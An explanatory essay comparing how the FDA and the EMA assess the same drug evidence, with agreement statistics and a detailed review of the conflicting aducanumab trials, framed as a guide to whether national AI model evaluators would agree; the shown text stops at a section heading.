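# When the FDA and the EMA judge the same drug evidence differently, and what this suggests about national AI evaluators

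## How the FDA and the EMA decide on a new drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judge whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States and the European Union. Each starts from a dossier, the package of trial results and analyses that a company submits. They usually agree, but sometimes their experts read the same trials and reach opposite conclusions. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, while the EMA's scientific committee recommended refusal. In 2024 that committee rejected lecanemab, which the FDA had already approved, before accepting it for a narrower group of patients. Several governments now have public bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Drug regulators sometimes disagree despite having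 decades of practice and much more settled methods, so their reasons for disagreeing are relevant to whether these bodies will reach the same conclusion about the same model.

### A dossier in the United States

After finishing its pivotal trials, the trials on which its case for approval mainly rests, a company applies to the FDA for a particular indication, meaning a stated disease and group of patients. The agency assigns the application to a team of its own physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and chemists. The company provides data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can rerun the company's analyses and try others. Reviewers in each discipline write up their findings, and they do not have to agree with one another. For a drug with a new active substance, the FDA aims to finish within ten months of accepting the application, or six if it has given the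 drug priority.

If an application raises a hard question, the FDA may call an advisory committee of outside experts, though it does not do so for most applications. The committee meets in public, hears from both the company and the FDA's reviewers, and votes on questions that FDA staff have written. The vote is not binding, so officials can approve a drug that nearly every adviser opposed.

A senior FDA official then signs the decision, and that official's superiors can overrule it. The FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong with the application. A company that receives this letter can do more work and apply again. It can also insist on a hearing and a formal order, and then ask a federal appeals court to set the order aside, but companies seldom do this.

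The officials who sign apply a test that Congress has changed over time. The 1938 law dealt with safety, and Congress added effectiveness in 1962, according to a US Supreme Court opinion available from FindLaw. The official text of the current statute, govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates the work to the FDA, to refuse an application on any of several grounds. These include inadequate safety testing, tests that fail to show that the drug is safe under the conditions on its proposed label, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect the company claims for it.

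Congress defined substantial evidence as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, on which qualified experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works as its label claims. The word "could" allows an official to find the standard met even if some qualified experts remain unconvinced. The FDA has traditionally read the plural "investigations" as requiring two positive trials, but the statute also lets the agency accept one adequate trial together with confirmatory evidence. The definition does not specify how to judge a drug when two trials have opposite results.

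The FDA considers a drug's harms mainly when judging whether it is "safe". No effective drug is harmless, so in practice FDA officials call a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients described on its label. Congress has told the agency to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but specified that the framework does not change the criteria for approval. The FDA licenses antibodies, including aducanumab and lecanemab, under a separate law on biological products, but applies the same standard of evidence to them.

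### The same dossier in the European Union

A company seeking approval for a new Alzheimer's drug in the EU must apply to the EMA rather than to a national regulator, because EU law requires new active substances for neurodegenerative disorders to go through the EU-wide procedure (European Union, 2004). EMA staff mostly coordinate the review. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), whose members come largely from the national medicines agencies, assesses the scientific evidence.

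Two of those members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead the assessment, each with a team of assessors. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), the CHMP has 210 days from a valid application to reach its opinion. The analysis of the data must take at least 80 of those days unless both rapporteurs finish sooner. The committee sends the company written questions and may invite it to explain itself in person. The time the company takes to prepare its answers doesn't count toward the 210 days, so a review commonly lasts a year or more. The CHMP can also consult a group of outside specialists, which meets in private, unlike an American advisory committee.

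The members then try to reach a consensus and vote if they can't. Each member state has one vote, as does each of up to five additional experts. The opinion passes by majority, and members who disagree can attach their reasons. In the US, one official signs the decision, with reviewers below and superiors above. A European opinion needs the support of more than a dozen people from different national agencies, so a single determined official has less power over the result, though this doesn't necessarily make the committee more cautious than the FDA.

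A company that disputes the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from receipt of the opinion to give its detailed grounds. The CHMP then has 60 days to answer. It must appoint a different rapporteur, and it may consider only the points the company raises and only the data that existed at the time of the first opinion. If the CHMP reverses itself, the company must therefore have persuaded members to read the same data differently, or asked for a narrower indication in which those data look better.

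The EMA's final opinion is only a recommendation, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*). The Commission has 15 days to draft a decision and must explain in detail any departure from the EMA's opinion. Member states normally get 22 days to comment in writing, through a standing committee of their representatives. If their comments raise important scientific questions that the EMA has not addressed, the file goes back to the agency. The Commission nearly always follows the CHMP, so scientific disagreement with the FDA can be seen in the CHMP's opinion. Neither the FDA nor the CHMP considers the drug's price. In Europe, national governments do, and they may decline to pay for a drug that the Commission has authorised.

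*Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, Article 12* (2004) requires the EU authorities to refuse a drug if the applicant has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy. The EU's general directive on medicines defines the benefit-risk balance as an evaluation of a drug's positive therapeutic effects in relation to its risks. For national authorisations, the directive makes an unfavourable balance a separate ground for refusal. For every drug it assesses, the CHMP asks whether the benefits outweigh the harms in the patients for whom the company wants to sell it.

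The two legal tests are more alike than their wording suggests. Both require evidence that the drug works, and both allow the regulator to refuse a drug that works but does too much harm. Neither law sets a minimum benefit or specifies how much benefit outweighs a given harm. Two careful reviewers could therefore apply the same test to the same evidence and disagree, so it is hard to attribute a split decision to the wording of the ordinary legal tests alone.

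### Two routes for incomplete evidence

The laws differ more clearly when a company wants to sell a drug before the evidence is complete. The decision then depends largely on a surrogate endpoint, which is measured instead of how patients feel, function or survive. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate for longer life in many cancer trials, and the amount of amyloid protein in the brain is a surrogate in Alzheimer's trials.

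Congress set out the American route, accelerated approval, in *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* (govinfo). The European counterpart is the conditional marketing authorisation. In *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis (2020) compared the rules of the two routes and how the agencies had used them.

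| Condition | Accelerated approval (US) | Conditional marketing authorisation (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of disease | Serious or life-threatening | Seriously debilitating or life-threatening; also rare diseases and public health emergencies |
| Existing treatments | FDA considers whether alternatives exist; the drug should offer a meaningful advantage over them | Drug must meet an unmet medical need |
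| Proof at the time of approval | An effect on a surrogate endpoint, or on an early clinical endpoint, that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit; sufficient evidence of safety | A positive benefit-risk balance, on less complete data than usual |
| Reason not to wait | No separate test, though FDA considers how severe, rare or common the disease is | Benefit of immediate availability must outweigh the risk from the missing data |
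| Later studies | FDA may require them and must then set their terms by the date of approval; if it requires none, it must publish its reasons | Company must be likely to be able to supply comprehensive data, and takes on an obligation to do so |
| Renewal | No annual renewal | Annual review until the company has met its obligations |
| New uses of a drug already on the market | Eligible | Not eligible |
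| Ways to end it | Faster withdrawal if the company drags its feet, if the later study fails to verify the benefit, or if other evidence counts against the drug | Regulators can vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation |

The row on proof matters most. Accelerated approval changes which effect the evidence has to establish, but Congress stated that it leaves the substantial-evidence standard as it was. A company still needs good trials to show that its drug moves the surrogate, but the FDA may rely on other evidence, such as epidemiology or the biology of the disease, to judge whether the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The statute attaches no probability to that phrase. The agency can therefore approve a drug while its benefit is still a prediction, and leave a later trial to test it.

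The CHMP has no such option. It may accept shorter or smaller studies and wait for the rest, but it can recommend a drug only if it concludes, at the time of its opinion, that the known benefits already outweigh the risks. A surrogate can support that conclusion if the members trust it enough. If they don't, the applicant can't make up for it by promising further trials. So a drug that plainly clears amyloid from the brain but has a doubtful effect on patients' symptoms could qualify under the American rule and fail under the European one, even if the two agencies agreed about the data. This difference in law can explain part of a split between the agencies, which their ordinary approval tests cannot.

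The type of approval a drug receives, however, is only a rough guide to the strength of its evidence. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues compared 21 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA, conditional authorisation from the EMA, or both, and on which the EMA had reached an outcome between 2009 and 2013. Only four had received both. For twelve, one agency used its special route and the other granted ordinary approval, although most applications rested on identical pivotal trials. Neither agency was consistently stricter. The sample is small and covers only cancer, but it suggests that the choice of route is itself a judgement about the evidence, one that regulators and companies partly negotiate.

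The same study gives reason to doubt that companies will deliver the promised evidence on time. After a median of more than seven years, they were late with 40 per cent of the studies that the FDA had required after accelerated approval, and with 61 per cent of those attached to European conditional authorisations. At the end of 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory study be under way before approval and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA did not have these powers when it decided on aducanumab in 2021.

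### What the EU reform changes

The EU has since rewritten its medicines law, but too late to affect either Alzheimer's drug. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) reports that the European Parliament completed the legislative process on 25 November 2026. The new regulation will replace the one from 2004. It enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it applies only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026). The time limit for the scientific assessment will then fall from 210 to 180 days, and the EMA will cut its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping the CHMP. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains that the existing rules continue until the new provisions apply, so a dossier that reaches the EMA at the end of 2026 still starts under the 2004 procedure.

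### The Alzheimer's terms

The two Alzheimer's cases depend on an old dispute about what causes the disease. Patients' brains contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up leads to tangles of a second protein, tau, then the death of nerve cells, then dementia. The best evidence for the hypothesis is that rare inherited mutations altering amyloid production cause Alzheimer's in middle age. But many older people have plaques without dementia, and a long series of drugs aimed at amyloid failed to help patients. Even if amyloid does start the disease, removing it after symptoms appear may be too late to help.

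Aducanumab and lecanemab are antibodies that bind to amyloid and help the body clear it. Doctors can see the plaques shrink on a brain scan, which makes amyloid a tempting surrogate endpoint. The scan doesn't show whether the patient is better off, so the main trials measured that with the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. Each area is scored from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse. A trial compares how much the average score rises on the drug and on placebo, usually over 18 months. Both groups get worse, so success means a slower decline. One patient's score can change by as little as half a point, and experts disagree about how large a difference between group averages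 a patient or family would notice.

The main harm is amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), so called because they appear on brain scans. ARIA-E is swelling and ARIA-H is bleeding, usually in tiny spots. Most patients with ARIA feel nothing and recover, but a few have seizures or large bleeds, and some have died. The risk depends heavily on a gene variant, ApoE4, which also raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Everyone inherits two copies of the ApoE gene, and the roughly 15 per cent of Alzheimer's patients in whom both are ApoE4 have the highest risk of ARIA. A drug's benefit-risk balance can therefore differ between two patients with the same diagnosis, and a regulator that finds it negative for all patients together may find it positive once the indication excludes those with two copies of ApoE4.

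## How often the agencies disagree, and whether the evidence was the same

Outright splits like those over aducanumab and lecanemab are uncommon. The best count is in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019), a study by officials of the two agencies, who worked mostly from the review documents that both publish. It compared decisions on 107 applications for new drugs that had an outcome at both agencies between 2014 and 2016. The first decisions matched in 98 cases, or 92 per cent (the abstract gives 91).

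| First decision | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA approved | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| EMA did not approve | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 16 | 107 |

Of the eight applications that neither agency approved, both agencies rejected four. The FDA rejected the other four, and the companies withdrew their European applications. Companies usually withdraw when they expect a negative opinion, so it seems fair to count these four as agreement.

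In this sample, the FDA was stricter than the EMA on first decisions, although the Alzheimer's cases alone might suggest the opposite. In eight of the nine disagreements, the EMA approved the drug and the FDA did not. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, identifies the one exception as ixazomib, a treatment for multiple myeloma, which the EMA later accepted. After companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examinations, agreement rose to 98 per cent. The agencies still differed on only two drugs, the fertility treatment corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, both of which the EMA had approved.

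Many of the early disagreements had more to do with procedure than with science. The CHMP can pause its review while a company supplies more data, whereas the FDA is less able to wait and may send a complete response letter. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it usually relied on additional data that the EMA had already received during its first review. The same gap in a dossier could therefore delay approval in Europe and lead to rejection in the United States.

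The officials also looked at why the agencies differed on the verdict, the type of approval or the indication. The most common reason was that the agencies had drawn different conclusions about efficacy. The second most common was a difference in the clinical data, according to the EMA's summary of the study. A legal commentary by Paquet mentions other causes, including doubts about data integrity, the quality of the drug and the manufacturing process.

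The study counted two verdicts as a match even if one agency granted ordinary approval and the other provisional approval, so matching verdicts can include considerable disagreement. Among 25 cancer drugs, the FDA used accelerated approval for 12, while the EMA used conditional authorisation, or a related route for exceptional circumstances, for seven. For eight haematology drugs, the numbers were five and two. Companies had often applied to the EMA later, with further trials or longer follow-up, and the EMA was then more likely to grant ordinary approval or a broader indication.

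The study covers only three years and leaves out important categories of biological products. Brennan lists four drugs that the FDA had approved and that then failed in Europe in 2018 and 2019. Three received negative CHMP opinions, and the company behind the fourth withdrew its application after the committee raised questions. Without a count of the other applications in that period, four cases don't establish a trend, but as in the Alzheimer's splits, the FDA approved drugs that failed in Europe.

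### How much agreement chance would produce

Much of the 92 per cent agreement could arise by chance, because both agencies approve most of the drugs they assess. If two agencies each approved 95 per cent of applications at random, independently of each other, they would both approve a given drug with probability 0.95² (0.9025) and both reject it with probability 0.05² (0.0025), so they would agree 90.5 per cent of the time.

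Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two judges, corrects for this. It is defined as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect if each judge kept the same approval rate but decided independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa can be calculated from the counts in the table. The EMA initially approved 98 of the 107 drugs and the FDA 91, so by chance alone both would approve 98/107 × 91/107 = 77.9 per cent of the drugs and both would reject 9/107 × 16/107 = 1.3 per cent. Adding these gives a pₑ of about 0.79, well below the 0.905 of the imaginary agencies, because the real ones initially rejected more applications. Kappa is then (0.916 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or about 0.60, which means that agreement was about 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect. The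 estimate is imprecise because the sample contains only nine splits, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.85.

The agencies usually agree, but less often when a drug's approval is in doubt. Of the 91 drugs that the FDA approved at first, the EMA approved all but one. Of the 17 drugs that at least one agency did not approve at first, the two agencies agreed on only eight. Even allowing for the disagreements that procedure created, eight in 17 is a better guide to whether a second regulator would catch the same bad drug than the overall agreement rate of 92 per cent.

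Kappa has a weakness too, and no single number describes agreement well when rejections are this rare. The later decisions show why. If the eight applications that failed at both agencies were never approved, kappa for the final verdicts would be about 0.88. If both agencies eventually approved all eight, kappa would be zero, because the EMA would have approved every drug and its verdicts would no longer distinguish between them. In both cases, the agencies would agree on 105 of the 107 drugs.

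### Agreement on thinner evidence

Both agencies also decide which experimental drugs deserve priority during development, and they often refuse companies' requests for it. The FDA grants Breakthrough Therapy status, or Regenerative Medicine Advanced Therapy (RMAT) status for products such as cell and gene therapies. The EMA's scheme is called PRIME (Priority Medicines). A successful company gets closer advice and more attention from senior staff, but not permission to sell the drug. The data at this stage are usually preliminary.

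In *Considering Global Development* (2022), Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, who also worked for the two agencies, compared 176 products for which companies had sought priority status from both. The agencies agreed on 112, or 63.6 per cent. Excluding requests for the FDA's regenerative medicine advanced therapy (RMAT) designation, they agreed on 93 of 151, granting 42 and denying 51, and disagreed on 58.

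The agencies would agree on about half of those 151 requests by chance alone. The published figures do not give the direction of every disagreement, but they give enough to place kappa between 0.23 and 0.27. That is less than half the kappa for first decisions on marketing applications.

With access to both agencies' internal records, Hanaizi and colleagues could look for the reason behind each of the 58 splits:

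| Reason | Splits |
|---|---|
| Companies had submitted different data | 7 |
| The programmes had different policies | 13 |
| Patients in the two regions had different treatments available | 4 |
| The agencies interpreted the same data differently | 34 |

Most of the policy cases arose because PRIME is meant for drugs in early development, while the FDA accepts requests at any stage. The EMA denied ten requests because the product was too far along. The researchers found no general pattern in the 34 differences of interpretation, where the EMA denied 23 requests and the FDA denied 11. Seven of the 34 concerned cancer drugs, and the EMA denied all seven requests while the FDA granted them. The experts had differed over whether there were enough data, whether the early results were strong enough, or whether the endpoint mattered to patients.

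Excluding the 24 disagreements that had some other explanation, but keeping every agreement, leaves 127 requests. The agencies agreed on 93 of these, or 73 per cent, with a kappa of about 0.47. This calculation favours agreement, because some of the agreements may also have rested on different data or rules, yet the result is still lower than the figure for marketing applications.

For the special-route cancer drugs that Salcher-Konrad and colleagues studied, the rate of agreement lies somewhere in between. Both agencies approved 16 of the 21 uses, or 76 per cent. Four had only American approval and one had only European approval. The comparable group in the joint study is the 99 drugs that at least one agency approved at first. Both approved 90 of these, or 91 per cent.

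These figures suggest that regulators agree less when the evidence is thinner, as one would expect if they have to fill the gaps with judgement. They don't prove it, because experts assessing a priority request predict a drug's promise, while those assessing a marketing application judge whether the company has demonstrated a benefit. Selection must also raise agreement on marketing applications, because companies abandon many weak drugs before applying to sell them, probably including many on which two agencies would have disagreed.

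### What counts as the same evidence

High agreement does not mean that the agencies saw the same data. The FDA found that it and the EMA had reached the same outcome on 95 per cent of the generic drugs that the same company submitted to both between 2017 and 2020, but it did not check how similar the data were. Checking takes more than confirming that both dossiers contain a trial with the same name. Two reviews rest on the same evidence only if four things match:

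- **Trial.** Both agencies rely on the same pivotal trial, or the same set of them.
- **Population.** They judge the drug in the same patients. One agency may analyse everyone who took part while the other looks at a subgroup.
- **Endpoint.** They use the same measure of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage or survival.
- **Data cut-off date.** They use results collected up to the same day. Researchers often follow patients for years after a first analysis, and a later cut-off can reveal that an early benefit has faded or that a rare harm has appeared.

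Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, applied much the same test to cancer drugs. They examined 36 drug uses that received their first expedited approval from the FDA between 2019 and 2023, 28 of which the EU later authorised. Of these 28 authorisations, 24 rested on the same pivotal trial as the FDA's approval. For the other four, the EMA relied instead on the confirmatory trials that the FDA had used to convert its own approval into an ordinary one.

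Even among those 24, the evidence rarely matched. The EMA used a different cut-off date in 21, typically a later one, by a median of 193 days (136 in the abstract). It used a different population in 16, and a broader one than the FDA's in 11 of those. Only the primary endpoint was nearly always the same. Just one of the 28 European authorisations matched the FDA's on the type of approval and all four parts of the evidence.

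Six more months of follow-up could noticeably change the estimate of how long tumours stay under control, because most of these trials had no comparison group and nearly all of the FDA's had fewer than 200 patients. Where the EMA also used an expedited route, companies applied to it a median of only 27 days after applying to the FDA. The gap in cut-off dates was much longer, so it probably arose during the reviews, which took a median of 419 days in Europe and 214 in the United States. Kim and colleagues suggest that the EMA puts more weight on mature data, but it isn't clear from their records how often the agency demanded an update and how often a company simply had one to offer.

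In other cases the delay begins before the EMA receives an application. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe et al., 2022) covers cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019. Companies filed 72 per cent of the applications with the FDA first. For 12 drugs, they applied in Europe only after the FDA had approved the drug.

The FDA and EMA can also receive different results for the same trial, so their reviewers may wrongly believe they are discussing the same numbers. According to RAPS, a news service for regulatory professionals, Elsallab and colleagues compared 19 trials and found that the results for the main outcomes differed between the two submissions in 13 of them, by more than 10 per cent in six. Some of the differences may reflect different submission dates or rules for the analysis, and they don't imply that a company misled anyone.

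Kim and colleagues can't show whether these differences in evidence cause the agencies to disagree, because they studied only drugs that both agencies had approved. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications*, a study of new cancer drugs over three years, found that the agencies often approved a drug for different groups of patients, and that neither the maturity of the data nor the design of the pivotal trials explained this. It suggested that differences in policy were a likelier cause. Among the priority requests, too, differences in evidence seem to explain few of the disagreements, since only seven of 58 involved different data, although the published method doesn't mention a check on data cut-off dates.

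Regulators have also reached opposite conclusions about efficacy from what was clearly the same trial. Brennan describes one such split over glutamine for sickle cell disease, and Citeline's *Oncopeptides’ Melflufen* describes another over a myeloma drug. The agencies often have different data, which may explain some disagreements but can't explain most of the splits whose causes anyone has traced.

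### Drugs that only one agency approved

Some counts make the agencies seem to disagree much more often. Lau and Seifert compared the official lists of new drugs for 2013 to 2023 and found that both agencies had approved 347 in that period, only the FDA had approved 185, and only the EMA had approved 42. Treating all 227 drugs approved by only one agency as disagreements would give a rate of 40 per cent, nearly five times the 8 per cent in the joint study.

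Approval by only one agency doesn't necessarily mean the two disagreed, because the other may never have been asked to assess the drug. Approval lists don't show whether an application was never made or is still pending. Of the 185 drugs approved only in the US, 43 were approved in 2023, the last year of the count, so some may have been waiting for a European decision. Lau and Seifert also left out drugs that European countries had authorised nationally. Of the 42 approved only in Europe, nine were for COVID-19, and many COVID-19 products reached American patients under emergency authorisations, which do not count as approvals.

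A study of drugs for rare diseases gives an idea of how often companies win FDA approval but never apply to the EMA. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026) followed 814 FDA approvals of such drugs, each for a particular indication, from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2023, 271 of them had no EU authorisation. The EMA had refused nine, and companies had withdrawn 11 others while the EMA was assessing them. Another 19 had once had an authorisation that the company withdrew or the authorities suspended, and 30 received one in 2024 or 2025. That left 202, or 75 per cent of the 271. Ding and colleagues concluded that companies had never submitted most of these 202 to the EMA.

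Judging by the same figures, companies had taken about 580 of the 814 approvals through a European review by the end of 2023. The 20 refusals and withdrawals were roughly 3 per cent of those reviews. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise concluded that the agencies often reach the same decision on rare-disease drugs when companies apply to both.

The estimate probably understates how often the agencies disagree. Ding and colleagues reached their conclusion by elimination, not from records of what companies had submitted, and they did not observe why companies chose not to apply. Small companies' drugs were much less likely than large companies' to have European authorisation, which fits Ding and colleagues' suggestion that many firms expected a European launch to earn too little. But a company that expects a refusal also has good reason not to apply,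 and the statistics don't count such disagreements. The rate at which the EMA would reject FDA-approved drugs if it assessed them all is unknown.

Comparisons of approval routes can also make the agencies seem to disagree more than they do. BioCentury's *Quantifying overlap in FDA and EMA expedited approvals* (2021) identified 196 drugs with an expedited approval from at least one agency, but only 57 (29 per cent) had one from both. A drug could have an expedited approval from only one agency because the other had refused it, had never received an application for it, or had found the evidence strong enough for ordinary approval.

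### Cooperation before a decision

The agencies have worked more closely together since 2003, and some of that work could prevent disagreements. In parallel scientific advice, a company takes its questions about a planned trial to both agencies, which discuss them together and then answer separately. The company can then try to design one trial that satisfies both, including in its choice of endpoint. Specialists from the agencies also hold regular calls in groups called clusters, on subjects such as cancer, vaccines, rare diseases and statistics. Assessors can learn about their counterparts' concerns on these calls, but the EMA stresses that the clusters are "not forums for shared decision-making".

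Project Orbis, which the FDA began in 2019 with the Australian and Canadian regulators, goes further for cancer drugs. It was set up so that companies could apply in several countries at about the same time and the regulators could review the drug concurrently. Kim and colleagues mention it as a way to bring agencies closer together. Simultaneous applications would remove one reason for different cut-off dates, though a slower regulator could still end up with later data.

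It is less clear whether any of this cooperation raises agreement. Kashoki and colleagues took their high concordance as a sign that cooperation has a positive effect, according to ESMO's *EMA FDA analysis shows high degree of alignment in marketing application decisions*. It may well have, but the agencies also apply similar legal tests, follow many of the same international guidelines and usually receive much the same trials, so they might have agreed nearly as often without the calls. Separating these influences would require comparing similar drugs with and without joint discussion, which none of these studies did. A comparison that ignored how hard the applications were could even make cooperation look harmful, if officials spend most of their time together on the hardest ones.

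Cooperation doesn't guarantee agreement. The agencies were already holding these discussions when they reached different decisions on 38 per cent of the requests for Breakthrough and PRIME status. Pink Sheet's *Regional Comparisons* reported that regulators from the United States, Canada, the EU, Switzerland and Japan, speaking at a cancer conference, discussed both the benefits of their calls with each other and why they might still decide differently.

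Australia's record shows why a high rate of agreement can be hard to interpret. Its regulator matched the FDA on the type of approval and all four parts of the evidence in five of the 18 cancer approvals that Kim and colleagues could assess, compared with one in 28 for the EMA. But companies applied in Australia a median of almost a year after applying to the FDA, so most of these reviews can't have been concurrent. Australian rules also let the regulator save work by basing its assessment largely on that of a trusted foreign agency. Kim and colleagues think the five full matches reflect direct use of the FDA's review. If so, these matches add little independent support for the FDA's judgement.

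## Aducanumab: two conflicting trials and a surrogate endpoint

Biogen, an American drug company, tested aducanumab in two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which had the same design so that each could confirm the other. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than patients on placebo, but in ENGAGE they did not. These two trials were the core of the dossiers on which the FDA and the CHMP disagreed.

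### One design, two results

The FDA (2021) described the trials' design in its approval memorandum. Investigators enrolled people aged 50 to 85 who had amyloid in the brain and either mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia. They randomly assigned equal numbers of patients to a low dose, a high dose or placebo, infused every four weeks. The main measure was the change in CDR-SB after 78 weeks. Biogen planned for at least 450 patients in each group, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between drug and placebo. According to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, EMERGE enrolled 1,643 patients, of whom 874 completed the trial, and ENGAGE enrolled 1,653, of whom 938 completed it.

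To reduce the risk of ARIA, Biogen at first limited carriers of the ApoE4 gene variant to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight in the high-dose groups, while non-carriers received 10 mg. About two-thirds of participants were carriers. In March 2017, with both trials under way, Biogen raised the carriers' high dose to 10 mg as well. Another amendment let patients who had paused treatment because of ARIA resume it and build up to their target dose.

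Biogen had also planned an interim check for futility, so that it could stop the trials early if success looked unlikely. Once about half the patients had had time to finish, an independent committee calculated each trial's conditional power. This is the chance of a significant final result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Biogen would treat the trials as futile if conditional power was below 20 per cent for both doses in both trials. It stopped them on 21 March 2019, using data up to 26 December 2018.

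The calculation assumed that the remaining patients in each trial would show the average effect seen across the two. That is reasonable if twin trials agree, but if they don't, it lowers the better trial's estimated chance of success. A trial that had shown EMERGE's final effect by its halfway point would have a conditional power of about 80 per cent if that effect continued, but only about 44 per cent if the remaining patients showed the average of the final EMERGE and ENGAGE results.

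Investigators had kept collecting data during the three months before the announcement. When Biogen applied its planned primary analysis to everything collected up to 20 March 2019, the high dose showed a significant benefit in EMERGE. In ENGAGE, according to Biogen's *Clinical Study Report 221AD301*, the high-dose group no longer did markedly worse than placebo, but it did no better either. Many outsiders found the reversal suspicious, although stopping a trial because it seems to be failing doesn't make a false positive more likely, unlike stopping it because it seems to be succeeding. The more serious problem was that many patients had not finished the trials, so the 78-week comparison was based on fewer people than Biogen had intended.

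*Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the high-dose results for the two trials. The last row is a simple pooled estimate calculated from those results.

| Trial | Difference from placebo in CDR-SB (negative favours the drug) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | −0.39 | −0.69 to −0.09 | 0.012 |
| ENGAGE | +0.03 | −0.26 to 0.33 | 0.833 |
| Pooled | −0.18 | −0.39 to 0.03 | 0.10 |

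In EMERGE, the average score rose by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, so patients on the drug declined 22 per cent less. To pool the trials, one weights each result by its precision. Dividing the width of each confidence interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.153 and 0.151, and the weights are one over the square of these, or 42.7 and 44.1. The pooled difference is then

(42.7 × −0.39 + 44.1 × 0.03) / 86.8 = −0.18,

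with a standard error of 1/√86.8, or 0.107.

This is about a tenth of the decline on placebo in EMERGE. The interval includes zero and excludes the half-point benefit that Biogen designed the trials to detect. Pooling assumes that both trials measured the same underlying effect, but the difference between their results is large enough to make that doubtful (p = 0.05). A random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ between trials, gives almost the same average but a wider interval, −0.59 to 0.23. That interval is also rough because it comes from only two trials.

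If aducanumab did nothing, the chance that at least one of two trials would produce evidence of benefit as strong as EMERGE's would be about 1 per cent. If its true effect were the one measured in EMERGE, the chance of a result as poor as ENGAGE's would be about 0.3 per cent. Neither result would be very surprising if the true effect were near the pooled estimate, but that effect would be less than a fifth of a point on an 18-point scale.

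### Biogen's explanation for ENGAGE

Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received enough of the drug. Samantha Budd Haeberlein, who led its clinical development, divided the participants in both trials by whether they had enrolled before or after the 2017 dose increase. As Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?* reported, 18 per cent of the earlier group received all 14 possible infusions at 10 mg/kg, compared with 49 per cent of the later group. The two trials had enrolled patients at different rates, so they benefited unequally from the increase. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29 per cent of patients reached full dosing in EMERGE and 22 per cent in ENGAGE. The ENGAGE patients who received at least 14 full doses had results similar to those in EMERGE.

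The second explanation was the disproportionate number of patients with unusually fast disease progression in ENGAGE's high-dose group. A few such patients can noticeably shift a group's average.

Neither explanation is absurd, but the dosing figures explain little of the difference between the trials. If only full dosing helped, the extra seven patients in every hundred who received it would have to account for a gap of 0.42 points. Each would have to benefit by about six points, when the average patient on placebo lost less than two. If smaller doses helped too, the high-dose group in ENGAGE should have shown some benefit, since its patients received a good deal of the drug. Yet they did no better than patients on the low dose, which the FDA noted had similar results in both trials, slightly favourable but not significant.

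The result for patients who completed 14 full doses has another weakness. These patients had stayed in the trial and mostly avoided long interruptions for ARIA, so they may have differed from the average placebo patient in ways that affect decline. Randomisation makes the original groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that a subgroup is comparable when investigators select it afterwards by what happened during treatment.

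Analysts who already know that a trial has failed can also try many explanations (dose, age, region, speed of progression) and keep the ones that fit, some of which will fit by chance. They are less likely to look as hard for reasons the successful trial might have been lucky. Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, did look, and suggested that EMERGE's benefit might have come from placebo patients who declined unusually fast after the dose change. His analysis was exploratory too. Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, later concluded that faster decline on placebo did not explain the result and that Massie had made several other errors. But they thought the FDA's clinical review had gone too far in dismissing ENGAGE. Exploratory analyses like these are most useful for designing the next trial, which here would have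 given everyone in the treatment group the full dose from the start. According to Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*, the FDA's statisticians asked for a new trial.

### The dispute inside the FDA

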